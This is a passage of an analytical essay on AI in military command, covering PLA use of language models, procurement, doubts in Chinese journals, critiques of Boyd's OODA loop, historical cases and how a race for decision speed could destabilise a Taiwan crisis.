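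Companies exhibit at air shows to sell their products, and Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, warns that developers and vendors have an incentive to exaggerate what their tools can do. The PLA also keeps some of its work secret, and Kania thinks its real experiments almost certainly go beyond what companies display. For these reasons, NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders can't accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI. It also reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled battlefield command as the next development, though a distant one.

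Large language models have spread quickly through this work. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a version of Meta's LLaMA-13B further trained on about 100,000 military dialogues. The team, some of whom worked at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, built it because existing models invented too many facts to be trusted with intelligence. ChatBIT beat a similar model, Vicuna-13B, on every measure they used, but those measures compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer, so a high score doesn't show that a model can judge a battle well.

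The PLA has since moved to stronger Chinese models. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by BusinessWorld, found DeepSeek named in a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 and its rival Qwen in only one. *Aiwu Large Model+*, by Cui, Gao and colleagues, presents a system for planning tasks and passing orders to crewed and uncrewed vehicles. They work at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, which is separate from the PLA but also under the Central Military Commission.

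China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* gives the clearest report of a language model in regular use. It says that a PLA theatre command, one of the regional headquarters that would run a war, uses a commercial military model to organise the transport of ammunition. A defence academy uses the same product to plan strikes on targets that may soon move. Moving ammunition efficiently is valuable, and a transport mistake is easier to notice and reverse than a mistaken strike.

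Some of the published speeds deserve scrutiny. DefenseMirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used DeepSeek to generate 10,000 military scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human experts 48 hours. That would make the software 3,600 times faster, but it would also mean the experts could produce a scenario about every 17 seconds for two days without a break. Either the researchers assumed a very large team, or most of the scenarios are small variations on a few originals, with the weather or the number of tanks changed.

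### A staff officer for the beachhead

The most widely reported Chinese test of fast command is a simulated amphibious landing. Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology and other researchers described it in March 2026 in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*. Their program combines a language model with live battlefield data and does some of the work of a battalion's chief of staff. It sorts incoming reports and shows the commander the most urgent dangers and what information is still missing.

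The researchers compared it with five military experts, who averaged 12 years' service and had worked on amphibious warfare. In the scenario, troops and armour pushed inland from a beach while electronic jamming disrupted the flow of reports. The result that made the news was a 43 percent gain in speed.

Published accounts disagree about what the 43 percent speed advantage refers to. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) states that the program let the command team act 43 percent faster than before, which would compare people with and without the software. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, which relies on the South China Morning Post, states that the AI made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced commanders. That would compare the machine with people and would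 give little evidence of how quickly a commander using it can decide.

The 43 percent figure is ambiguous. It could mean that the time per decision fell by 43 percent, which would cut a ten-minute decision to 5.7 minutes, or that the rate of decisions rose by 43 percent, which would cut it to about seven.

The accounts also differ over what a second figure, an accuracy of more than 90 percent, measures. CW Pakistan applies it to recalling vital data under jamming, and The Defense Post applies it to identifying relevant information. Computers are good at recall, and tired officers do forget things, but a program can't recall a message that jamming blocked, such as a warning that the enemy has mined the road off the beach.

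Five experts are a small group, and the team that built the program also ran the comparison, whereas the US Air Force tested other companies' software in its DASH experiments. Both accounts cover speed and recall but not whether the landing went better. The test was also at battalion level, where a commander can settle many questions without asking a higher headquarters.

It is unclear whether any battalion has the program. CW Pakistan's headline says China is deploying it, but the article describes software built into a command platform that can support battalion operations. A news story headlined *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone* says only in its text that the PLA has "reportedly" deployed it.

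An earlier news story based on a paper in the same journal gives reason for caution. In January 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that a military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in the technology company Baidu fell 11.5 percent on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the paper showed no link between Baidu and the PLA. The journal belongs to a research institute of China's state shipbuilding company, so it is a serious publication with an interest in military technology, but a paper in it doesn't show that the military has fielded the program it describes.

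### What the PLA has asked for

The PLA's procurement requests are better evidence of its intentions. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used a language model to translate the documents and then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting.

Some of the requests closely resemble the theorists' articles. One was for a "collaborative tactical cloud" to connect reconnaissance and supporting fire with little delay. Another was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Several were for software that would read the world's news and social media, predict unrest or political crises, and help commanders plan a response.

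Most of the targeting requests were for finding, fixing and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage afterwards. Many concerned ships and submarines, which the PLA would need to locate in a war over Taiwan. If the PLA gets what it asked for, it will spot an American destroyer sooner. Whether anyone is then allowed to fire at it sooner depends on the PLA's rules of command, which it can't change by buying technology.

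Probasco and colleagues caution that the requests don't show whether any proposal led to something that worked or that the PLA adopted. Most of the budgets were small, and many of the deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the projects were prototypes and experiments. The collection also excludes anything classified and contains no requests for major weapons.

Still, the PLA published thousands of detailed procurement requests in two years, so it is trying to acquire AI as well as writing about it. Short deadlines and small budgets are also a sensible way to find out which ideas fail. The PLA limits this testing somewhat by requiring many bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies. It does, however, ask for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

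### Doubts in Chinese journals

Chinese specialists have been frank about the difficulties. For an earlier CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16 and civilian academics 12; the rest came from elsewhere or were of unknown origin. Most of the authors believed the United States was ahead.

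Many of them did not trust the AI of the time. They complained that it couldn't explain its recommendations, grasp abstract concepts or cope with conditions unlike those in its training. These complaints are partly out of date, since today's models can solve abstract problems that no system could in 2022. The complaint about explanations is less dated. A commander with ten minutes to approve a strike still needs some reason to believe the recommendation, and a language model's fluent explanation may not be the real reason it made that recommendation.

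Their complaints about data are more about storing and sharing it than about the quality of the AI, since a better model doesn't help a headquarters that can't get the data it needs. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy said that the military still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others described services and weapons that couldn't easily share data, and links too slow to carry all the video from drones.

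China also has very little combat data because it has fought no major war for more than four decades. Exercises can fill some of the gap, but several authors thought them too mild to resemble a real battle. Even combat data would be hard to use, because somebody has to label it correctly. If analysts record an inflatable decoy as a destroyed missile launcher, the software learns to mistake decoys for launchers.

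The authors proposed remedies including simulations, methods that learn from few examples, and help from commercial companies. Today's large models need fewer military examples because they already have a great deal of general knowledge, which makes the shortage less serious but doesn't remove it. No model can learn from public text how an American carrier group would behave under a large Chinese missile attack, because no such attack has ever happened.

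Bresnick notes that the authors may not know about the PLA's latest secret work, and that censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. Bresnick counted an author's recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that China was weak in it, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That inference is often reasonable, but engineers everywhere recommend more research in their own fields, so a recommendation does not always indicate a weakness.

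At least one of the old complaints persists. A Chinese study published in March 2026 addresses the problem that data platforms for command and control still do little to speed up decisions. It proposes using a language model to bring the fragmented data together.

### False reports and missing generals

Some of the data may also be false. *Peace Disease*, a CSIS report on the PLA's weaknesses (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), lists falsified training certificates, invented maintenance records and inflated evaluations among the effects of corruption. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued new disciplinary rules warning against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", according to Lim, so the leadership evidently believes this happens.

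Lim argues that Xi's purges make the problem worse. Officers who have seen their superiors purged have a strong reason to report good news. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, and General Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Only one of the six men Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 remained, a specialist in discipline who had never commanded troops in the field.

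If a brigade has 60 working vehicles but its commander reports 90, planning software will, within seconds, assign the brigade a sector that takes 90 vehicles to hold. A human planner could make the same mistake, but might know the commander and call to check. Software could catch some false reports by comparing them with fuel and repair records, unless those were falsified too.

This mainly affects software that plans operations from records of readiness, supplies and personnel, the kind the PLA would need to make up for weak commanders. Lim points out that programs that use sensor data, such as those that track submarines or recognise ships in satellite images, don't depend on what a nervous officer writes in a report.

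Lim found well over a hundred PLA Daily articles that discuss both AI and data integrity, but none that connects bad military data with officers' fear of punishment. Chinese officers may well see the connection but be unable to publish it. Whether or not they see it, they can't openly discuss how to fix the problem.

### Is the PLA betting too much on AI?

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, examined whether PLA writers overlook such problems. He reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. AI came up in 132 of them, and 40 discussed its use in decisions, more than discussed any other use.

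The writers discussed dangers such as biased data, enemy deception, weapons that escape control and wars that escalate faster than politicians can follow. Some still expected AI to take over in phases. At first, a commander would ask a language model about similar battles in history. Later, the model would write whole operational plans from the commander's guidance, and eventually it would dominate decisions throughout a battle.

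One writer suggested ignoring today's problems because AI may create a new kind of war in which they no longer matter. The writer compared them to horse manure in London in the early twentieth century. The city had 300,000 horses and no good way to deal with the manure, but cars made the problem irrelevant.

Takagi thinks this is where the PLA goes wrong. Takagi compares its theorists with Giulio Douhet, the Italian strategist who argued in the 1920s that bombers could win wars on their own by terrorising civilians. No country in the Second World War surrendered solely because of bombing, and defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. On this view, war depends on too many things for one technology to decide it, and opponents adapt.

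The comparison with Douhet is fair, but it also warns against dismissing AI. Douhet was wrong that aircraft were enough, yet a country that dismissed aircraft in 1925 would have made a worse mistake. The PLA writers who expected rapid progress in AI have also proved more accurate than those who, writing in the same year, thought it could approach human intelligence but not surpass it in the foreseeable future. Takagi's case is strongest against the belief that AI will make the ordinary problems of war disappear, because military AI, unlike cars, has to work while an enemy tries to deceive it.

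Kania is more worried about underestimating the PLA. Although PLA commentaries still mention the five incapables, Kania writes that a decade of progress "should not be dismissed". The PLA now has many more satellites, communications with several backups, and standing joint headquarters, which it lacked before 2016. Jones and colleagues, whose report is about the PLA's weaknesses, also accept that China has improved in almost every area.

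Takagi is mostly judging a theory of future war, while Kania is mostly judging command systems and training that already exist. The PLA can be wrong about the theory and still become considerably faster, for example if its ships share radar tracks and its officers practise against a difficult opponent.

### Two hours to get a yes

How much software speeds up a decision depends heavily on who has to approve it. Suppose a Chinese brigade finds an enemy missile battery. Its staff need 60 minutes to analyse the target and plan a strike, and higher headquarters takes another 120 to approve it, so the cycle lasts 180 minutes. Software that cuts the staff's work to five minutes makes that work 12 times faster, but it shortens the whole cycle by only 31 percent, to 125 minutes.

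Instant analysis would save only a third of the time. Halving approval time would save 60 minutes, more than the software does, and the PLA could do it by changing a rule.

Faster analysis can lengthen the wait for approval. Suppose a general needs 20 minutes to review each proposed strike, and so can handle three an hour. If the staff produces one proposal an hour, none has to wait. If software lets the staff produce 12 an hour, nine are waiting after the first hour, and the last of them won't get an answer for three more hours. By then the missile battery may have moved. To shorten the wait, the general can approve proposals without reading them properly, give the staff authority to strike certain targets, or let another program choose which proposals to read.

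These times are invented, since the PLA does not publish its own, but there are reasons to expect the real times to be long. A PLA unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the Party. Jones and colleagues think this dual system could cause disagreement in combat, slow a unit's response and limit its initiative. They also expect the PLA to have trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, hitting and assessing unplanned targets. They drew partly on interviews with American, Japanese, Taiwanese and other personnel who have dealt with Chinese forces directly, though not in a war.

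Central control need not slow every decision. Kania describes a PLA that keeps strategic decisions and the coordination of joint operations at the top while encouraging commanders at the front to use their initiative. A captain whose ship is under missile attack surely won't need Beijing's approval to shoot back. The vacancies on the Central Military Commission might even shorten the chain of command if Xi and his personal staff now decide directly, as Lim thinks possible. But every important decision would then have to wait for Xi, who has never commanded in war.

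The PLA can also approve strikes on fixed targets, such as airfields, months ahead. Planners can choose the aiming points early, and the commander and commissar have time to settle any disagreements, so on the day the missiles need only an order to launch. For moving targets, the PLA could use pre-delegation, which means authorising subordinates or machines in advance to act without asking again. But the Party would have to trust officers it has spent a decade criticising and purging.

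The PLA is therefore likely to be fastest in the opening hours of a war it has planned, when it strikes bases and headquarters already on its target list. It would probably slow down once surviving enemy ships and launchers had scattered and each new target needed approval from higher command.

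## Does the faster side win?

In air combat, where Boyd began, the side that notices and acts first usually wins. Speed also helps in missile defence and in strikes on targets that are about to move. The evidence that the faster side wins gets weaker as the fighting involves more people and lasts longer.

### Fights that last seconds

The best figures on air combat come from Vietnam. *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, by the American defence analyst Barry Watts, describes a detailed reconstruction of 112 air battles between December 1971 and January 1973 in which at least one side lost an aircraft. Of the crews who went down, 81 percent either did not know they were under attack or noticed too late to respond. Erich Hartmann, a German pilot who shot down 352 aircraft in the Second World War, gave almost the same figure for his own victims.

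Quicker decisions would have saved only some of the crews shot down in Vietnam. Slightly more than 20 percent saw the attack just before it hit them, and a few extra seconds might have been enough. About 60 percent never saw it coming, so deciding faster would not have helped them. Boyd's duel, in which two pilots watch each other and trade manoeuvres, therefore accounts for a minority of the losses. Stillion (2015) adds in *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* that many of the great aces of the Second World War avoided such duels because they were risky and seldom worked. They preferred to attack by surprise, break away and look around before trying again.

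Stillion also compiled more than 1,450 air victories since 1965 and found that most modern fights start before the pilots can see each other. An aircraft's speed and agility may now matter less than its sensors, the range of its missiles and how hard it is to detect. American tests support this. In simulator trials that began in 1981, crews fought more than 1,200 engagements, and the side with a new medium-range, radar-guided missile did better overall. But Watts reports that the most important factor was "situation awareness", knowing where everyone is and what they are about to do. In an earlier exercise over Nevada, four fighters met four others and all eight were "dead" within two minutes, which suggests that when both sides are quick, they may just lose more aircraft sooner.

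The case for speed is clearer in missile defence. Suppose a ship's radar first picks up a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away. The missile arrives in about 100 seconds at the speed of an airliner, or about 25 seconds at three times the speed of sound. An officer who needs a minute to confirm the threat and give an order has time to stop the slower missile but not the faster one. In *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (RSIS, 2025), the Singapore-based scholar Michael Raska expects future defences against hypersonic missiles to fire under rules set in advance, bypassing the usual human oversight.

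A fast decision can still be wrong and kill the wrong person. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) describes a case from 2003 in which the automated system of an American Patriot missile battery mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Its operators failed to correct the error, and an American F-18 pilot died.

Against a mobile target, greater speed matters most when it lets a strike land before the target moves. If a missile launcher drives off after ten minutes, a strike that takes nine minutes destroys it, while one that takes eleven hits an empty field. Cutting the time from three hours to one gains nothing, and cutting it from nine minutes to three only adds a margin for delays.

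In each of these cases, the people know what they want to hit and soon find out whether they hit it. A general deciding where to send a division, or a government deciding whether to open a second front, usually has neither advantage.

### Units on different clocks

In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, Daniels (2021) doubts that a model of one pilot against another can describe a whole force. A force has many loops that run at different speeds and depend on one another, so it can fail in more places, and speeding up one loop may not help the rest.

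Suppose a rocket battery has 60 rockets and a truck brings 60 more each day. If the battery fires one every 24 minutes, its supply lasts until the truck returns. If software halves the time per strike and the battery fires twice as often, it runs out after 12 hours. The extra speed is still worth having if those 12 hours decide the battle, but otherwise the battery spends half the day waiting for the truck.

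Boyd's defenders can reply that he knew this, since he wrote that the quick rhythm of small units has to fit within the slower rhythm of the units above them. Johnson cites scholars who argue that Boyd never meant the loop as a theory of strategic victory, but more as an analogy for how commanders and organisations adapt. That defends Boyd reasonably well, but it doesn't support using the loop to argue that speed wins wars.

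Greenwood and Hoffman, two retired Marine officers who admire Boyd, also defend his idea of tempo relative to an opponent. Yet they redesign the loop for strategy, where they think deciding quickly matters less than identifying the right problem, and where commanders, allies and specialists have to reach a shared understanding. They drop "act" because a high headquarters mostly tells others to act and then watches what happens. They also cite the American plan for defeating Japan in the Second World War, which took shape over 35 years. They have therefore conceded much of Daniels' argument about strategy, and the remaining dispute is mostly about whether to repair the loop or replace it.

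Daniels also argues that a force can go through its own loop so quickly that it loses touch with what the enemy is doing. For example, a platoon waiting in ambush beside a road destroys one truck if it fires as soon as the first one appears. If it waits four minutes, the whole column may be in range. The platoon needs to judge when to hold fire as well as be able to fire quickly.

Daniels also warns that talk of outpacing an enemy's loop can lead commanders to assume that the enemy thinks as they do and sees the same information. An enemy who plans to hide for ten years, for example, isn't trying to decide faster.

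### Faster steps, poorer understanding

Johnson uses Boyd's own theory to argue against automation. Software can help collect and sort reports faster, but orientation also draws on experience, culture and a sense of the politics around a battle, which Johnson thinks machines lack. If officers let software interpret the situation for them, they may complete the loop sooner but with a worse understanding of what they are doing.

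One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. Studies that Johnson cites found that people defer to machines more when a task is demanding, stressful and short of time. Commanders most want software to save them time under these same conditions, so human checks on its answers are likely to be weakest then.

Automation may also give officers less practice in making decisions. Johnson fears that junior officers who are used to generals intervening from afar won't know how to decide for themselves when communications fail. Software that always proposes the next move could have a similar effect. Boyd's fastest route through the loop depends on trained responses, and a lieutenant who has spent years approving suggestions will have fewer of them.

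Three months after making much of the case for speed in an essay for RSIS, Raska (2025) argues in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* that handing orientation to opaque algorithms produces brittle systems. They may work well in controlled conditions but fail when an enemy does something surprising or feeds them false data. Raska calls one result the "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems interpret and reinterpret the same events until nobody can tell what is known. For example, one program labels a truck as a missile launcher, a second uses that label to rank the truck as an urgent threat, and a third drafts a plan to destroy it. To the commander, the three systems appear to agree, but the second and third relied on the first one's guess.

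An unnamed defence expert whom Raska interviewed described a related problem. Militaries point their sensors according to what they have already analysed, and they analyse what they already believe they need to know. If they only speed up this loop, they could watch one valley more and more closely while missing the launchers in the next.

These warnings are sound, but people's orientation is often poor too. In the Minab strike, people had left the school listed as a military site, an error that software with a recent photograph might have caught. Johnson's claim that AI cannot reliably help people understand a strategic situation was also about the narrow systems of 2022, and today's models can handle far more unfamiliar problems. But Johnson's worry about pressure and trust applies even when the software is good. As programs improve, officers have better reasons to trust them and get less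 practice at catching the occasional serious mistake.

### More predictions, more judgements

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) questions the common assumption that replacing people with AI will make war faster. It divides decisions into prediction and judgement. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under a net is a tank. Judgement means deciding what each possible outcome is worth, such as whether destroying the tank justifies the risk to the house beside it. AI makes prediction easier, which increases the demand for judgement, just as a lower price for bread increases the demand for butter. A program that finds 1,000 possible targets instead of ten creates 990 more decisions about whether to strike.

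Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that what a military can automate depends on how much good data it has and how clear its goal is. Supply and administration often have both, so machines can do much of the work. Intelligence and planning may have plenty of data, but the judgements are hard, so people need to work with the software and keep checking it. Automation is riskiest when the goal is clear and the data is poor, because the machine will act despite the poor data and may hit the wrong target. Strategy and command usually have poor data and hard judgements, so they would leave these mainly to people. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they add that the good data and clear judgements that make AI useful in business may be missing in war.

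A commander can make some judgements in advance. A rule such as "strike any launcher more than a kilometre from a building" could settle hundreds of cases at once. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept this and note that it gives an organisation a reason to concentrate decisions at the top. But such rules work only for situations the commander foresaw. Under this one, the enemy could protect its launchers by parking them beside a hospital, and a strike would still be permitted if it parked them beside a refugee column in open country.

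Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to do this on purpose. Once AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever opponent will try to change the problem. The opponent may also attack the judgement behind the software by spreading false reports or dividing an alliance over whether a strike was justified. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive.

Some of this has dated, because the two wrote before large language models could draft plans and set out the arguments for and against each, which covers part of what they call judgement. They also match Boyd's orientation to prediction, although his version includes the culture and experience that influence what people value. Their argument still holds for choices about how much harm to accept and for what purpose. A model may well produce a sensible answer, but a government has to justify it to its own people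 and its allies, which can take longer than the military decision.

### When is the best time to decide?

These arguments all involve a trade-off that a simple calculation can show. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

A headquarters is trying to work out what an enemy brigade is doing. The longer the staff study the reports, the likelier they are to get it right, but the brigade may do something else in the meantime. Let the chance of a correct picture after *t* minutes be 1 − exp(−*t*/*a*), where a smaller *a* means that the staff understand sooner. Let the chance that the situation still holds be exp(−*t*/*b*), where a larger *b* means that it lasts longer. A decision is useful only if the picture is right and the situation still holds, so if the two are independent, its value is the product:

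(1 − exp(−*t*/*a*)) × exp(−*t*/*b*)

At first, an extra minute of study helps more than the delay hurts. Later, the staff have little left to learn, but the opportunity keeps shrinking. The best time to decide is when the two effects balance, at *t* = *a* ln(1 + *b*/*a*). With *a* = 10 and *b* = 60, that is after about 19 minutes.

| Time of decision | Picture is right | Situation still holds | Value |
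|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| 19 minutes | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 60 minutes | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 7 minutes, with better tools | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

A headquarters that decides after five minutes does about as badly as one that waits an hour, because the first usually acts on a wrong picture of the situation and the second usually acts on an outdated one.

The last row shows what happens if better tools cut *a* from 10 to 2, so that the staff learn five times as fast. The best time to decide falls to about seven minutes, and the value rises to 0.86 because the staff understand the situation sooner. If a rival without the tools also decided after seven minutes, its value would be 0.44, below the 0.62 it could have had by waiting.

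The enemy can change the numbers too. If decoys and false radio traffic raise *a* from 10 to 30, the best time becomes 33 minutes and the value falls to 0.38. This helps the enemy a great deal, even though it makes its own decisions no faster.

The calculation treats a wrong decision as useless but harmless, when some wrong decisions do harm. If a failed strike does as much harm as a successful one does good, the headquarters that decides after five minutes would do better not to strike at all. The old Marine advice that any decision is generally better than none suits a platoon under fire, which will suffer if it stays put, much better than it suits a headquarters choosing targets in a town.

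### Boyd's disputed history

Boyd relied on military history to extend his theory from aircraft to armies, and some historians think he got that history wrong. In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), the harshest of these critiques, the Australian writer Stephen Robinson argues that Boyd trusted the self-serving memoirs of German generals and the British theorist Basil Liddell Hart, who exaggerated how far speed and surprise had paralysed their opponents. At conferences in 1979 and 1980, two former German generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, contradicted several of the ideas Boyd and his associates put to them, but Robinson says Boyd ignored what he heard. Robinson also thinks that American manoeuvre warfare was really attrition in practice.

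In *Opportunity Lost*, Brown (2021), a Marine major, uses Boyd's archive to answer Robinson. Robinson used a 1978 version of "Patterns of Conflict", from before the conferences, to argue that Boyd never changed his mind. The archive has 33 versions of that briefing, several of them later than the one Robinson used, and 44 versions of Boyd's other briefings, all from after 1980. Brown also found recordings in which Boyd called Liddell Hart's book "a lot of garbage" and Liddell Hart a "chiropractor of war", so Boyd was not an uncritical disciple.

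This is a stronger defence of Boyd's honesty than of his history. Robinson should have checked the later briefings, but their existence doesn't prove that Boyd corrected his account of the Germans. Rob Ehlers, a retired Air Force intelligence officer who finds much of Boyd useful, writes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist* that Boyd refused to modify many of his views despite new evidence. Ehlers agrees with Robinson that German commanders mainly wanted to surround and destroy enemy armies. Disrupting the enemy's command was usually a bonus of moving fast enough to do this. But Ehlers thinks Robinson goes too far in dismissing the German campaigns from Poland to Greece, which were quick and successful.

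The dispute matters for any claim that fast decisions win wars. If French units collapsed in 1940 because they were confused, a side might get the same result by deciding faster. But if they collapsed because German tanks had cut them off from their supplies, faster decisions would not have been enough without the tanks' advance to the coast. French units were both confused and cut off, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Boyd's cases can't settle the question, because he chose them to illustrate a theory and didn't count how often the faster side lost.

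### Afghanistan and Iraq

The United States has had two long opportunities, in Iraq and Afghanistan, to test whether faster strikes bring political success. The American and PLA Daily figures both suggest that by 2003 its forces could hit some targets within minutes of finding them. They defeated the Iraqi army and occupied the country in three weeks, but an insurgency followed and the fighting went on for years. In Afghanistan, the Americans and their allies drove the Taliban from power in 2001, but the Taliban returned to Kabul in August 2021.

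The special operations task force in Iraq went from fewer than 20 raids a month in 2004 to about 300 a month in 2006, according to its commander, General Stanley McChrystal. It sped up largely by getting captured phones and documents to analysts quickly, so that one night's raid could supply the target for the next. This is close to what Boyd wanted, since the force was learning faster as well as striking faster. Yet 2006 was one of the worst years of the war. Violence fell sharply after 2007. The raids continued, but more American troops had also arrived and many Sunni tribes had turned against the insurgents, so historians still argue about how much the raids contributed.

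Ehlers blames the failure in Iraq mainly on policymakers, who expected a short war and a grateful, democratic ally. In both countries, senior leaders did not expect or plan for an insurgency. Robinson instead blames Boyd's influence, a claim Greenwood and Hoffman call "facile and hyperbolic". They are probably right, since Boyd didn't choose either war, and by 1986 he was warning that insurgents would try to fight long wars of attrition. According to Ehlers, Boyd thought insurgents would probably succeed if the government ignored people's real grievances.

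Speed may still have been useful in these wars, and slower strikes might have made things worse. But a strike that removes a bomb-maker in minutes doesn't give a village an honest police chief, which might take years. The insurgents could also wait out American commanders, who typically served for about a year. A Taliban commander who survived could plan past the next American commander's tour.

### Ukraine

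Ukraine is a better test of speed between two regular armies. RSIS reports that Ukrainian drones use AI to scan the battlefield, find threats and help coordinate strikes. People might take hours to search the video, while the software takes seconds and often lets Ukrainian forces hit a target before the Russians can respond. Raska adds that cheap commercial drones, modified by local companies, can identify and locate Russian positions even without GPS. The essay gives times only for searching the video, not for complete strikes.

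This speed clearly helped a smaller army make good use of scarce ammunition and survive against a larger one, but it did not produce a quick victory. Russia gained less than one percent of Ukraine's territory in 2024 and, according to Ukrainian figures, had more than 400,000 troops killed or wounded that year. Ukraine also lost heavily, and its 2023 counteroffensive had failed to break through.

Fast targeting may even have helped to cause the stalemate. To break through a front, an army traditionally gathers tanks, troops and fuel in one place. If drones can find them and direct fire at them within minutes, attackers have to spread out and advance in small groups, which rarely take much ground. Both armies can target this quickly, so neither has much advantage in tempo. Mines, trenches and shortages of trained troops also slowed the front, and nobody has separated their effects from those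 of the drones.

Greenwood and Hoffman see the war as a competition to learn and adapt, which takes much longer than carrying out a strike. In 2024, for example, Russian troops began using drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Ukrainian units that had become good at jamming had to find other defences, such as nets over the roads, and Ukraine soon built fibre-optic drones of its own. A lead in this slower cycle could last for months and mattered more than saving a few seconds in searching video, but up to early 2025 neither side had held a lead long enough to break through.

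## How could a race for speed turn a crisis into a war?

Two governments that believe speed wins wars may act on that belief in a crisis, whether or not it is true. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, China might send ships and aircraft to exercise around the island and hint at a blockade. American aircraft in Okinawa and Guam would be within reach of Chinese missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) puts the reach of PLA strikes at up to 1,500–2,000 nautical miles. American missiles could hit launchers, airfields and headquarters along the Chinese coast. Even if neither government wanted a war, faster decisions could lead to one in several ways.

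### The gain from striking first

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the basic logic when Americans feared a surprise attack by Soviet bombers. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could reason their way into a war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, so each has a reason to shoot first.

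A small model shows what speed does to this. Let peace cost a government nothing, a war that it starts cost *F*, and a war that the other side starts cost *S*. If the government waits and puts the chance of an attack at *q*, its expected cost is *q* × *S*. If it strikes, the cost is *F*. It therefore does better to strike when *q* is greater than *F*/*S*. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". (Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation and later leaked the Pentagon Papers.)

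With *S* at 100 and *F* at 80, a government should strike only if it thinks an attack on it is more than 80 percent likely. If faster targeting lets whoever strikes first destroy many of the other side's aircraft and launchers before they can move, and *F* falls to 40, the threshold falls to 40 percent. If the opponent has bought similar software, its threshold falls too, and each side knows that the other's has fallen.

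Schelling tried to show by rational calculation that fear could feed on itself until one side attacked, but at first he couldn't. He gave each side some basic chance of attacking for no good reason, through madness, ambition or a mistake. If both sides know these chances, and each is below the other side's threshold for striking, neither side has a reason to strike, and each can see that the other has none. If either chance is above the other side's threshold, both attack at once. These are the only two outcomes, so if each side's basic chance of attacking is 10 percent, a fall in the threshold from 80 to 40 percent makes no difference.

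Schelling found that the spiral returned when he added a warning system that makes mistakes. Such a system may mistake a seagull for a bomber or fail to recognize a real bomber, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. When danger rises, a sensible government demands less evidence before it reacts, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. The opponent sees this change and lowers its own standard of evidence.

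How far the danger grows depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each side has a 5 percent chance of attacking by mistake even when it feels safe, and that this chance rises by half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. Both chances settle at 10 percent. If they rise by nine-tenths of a point instead, they settle at 50 percent, which is below a threshold of 80 percent but above one of 40 percent. A race for speed could raise the risk in two ways, by lowering the threshold and by making each side react more strongly to the other's nervousness. Schelling compared the situation to two armed watchmen in the same dark building. Both would be safer if both were slower to shoot, but neither can see how ready the other is.

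A race for speed could start a war over Taiwan only if striking first were much better than striking second, which may well be true for conventional forces. Aircraft are crowded onto a few airfields, and Chinese launchers are easier to hit before they leave their garrisons. The PLA would also probably be fastest in the opening hours, when it would be attacking targets it had chosen in advance, and some Chinese officers have recommended such strikes.

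There are limits to how low *F* can fall, however. Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that destroying mobile launchers means tracking all of them at once, across a large country, and hitting them before they move again. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, doubts that an attacker could count on doing this.

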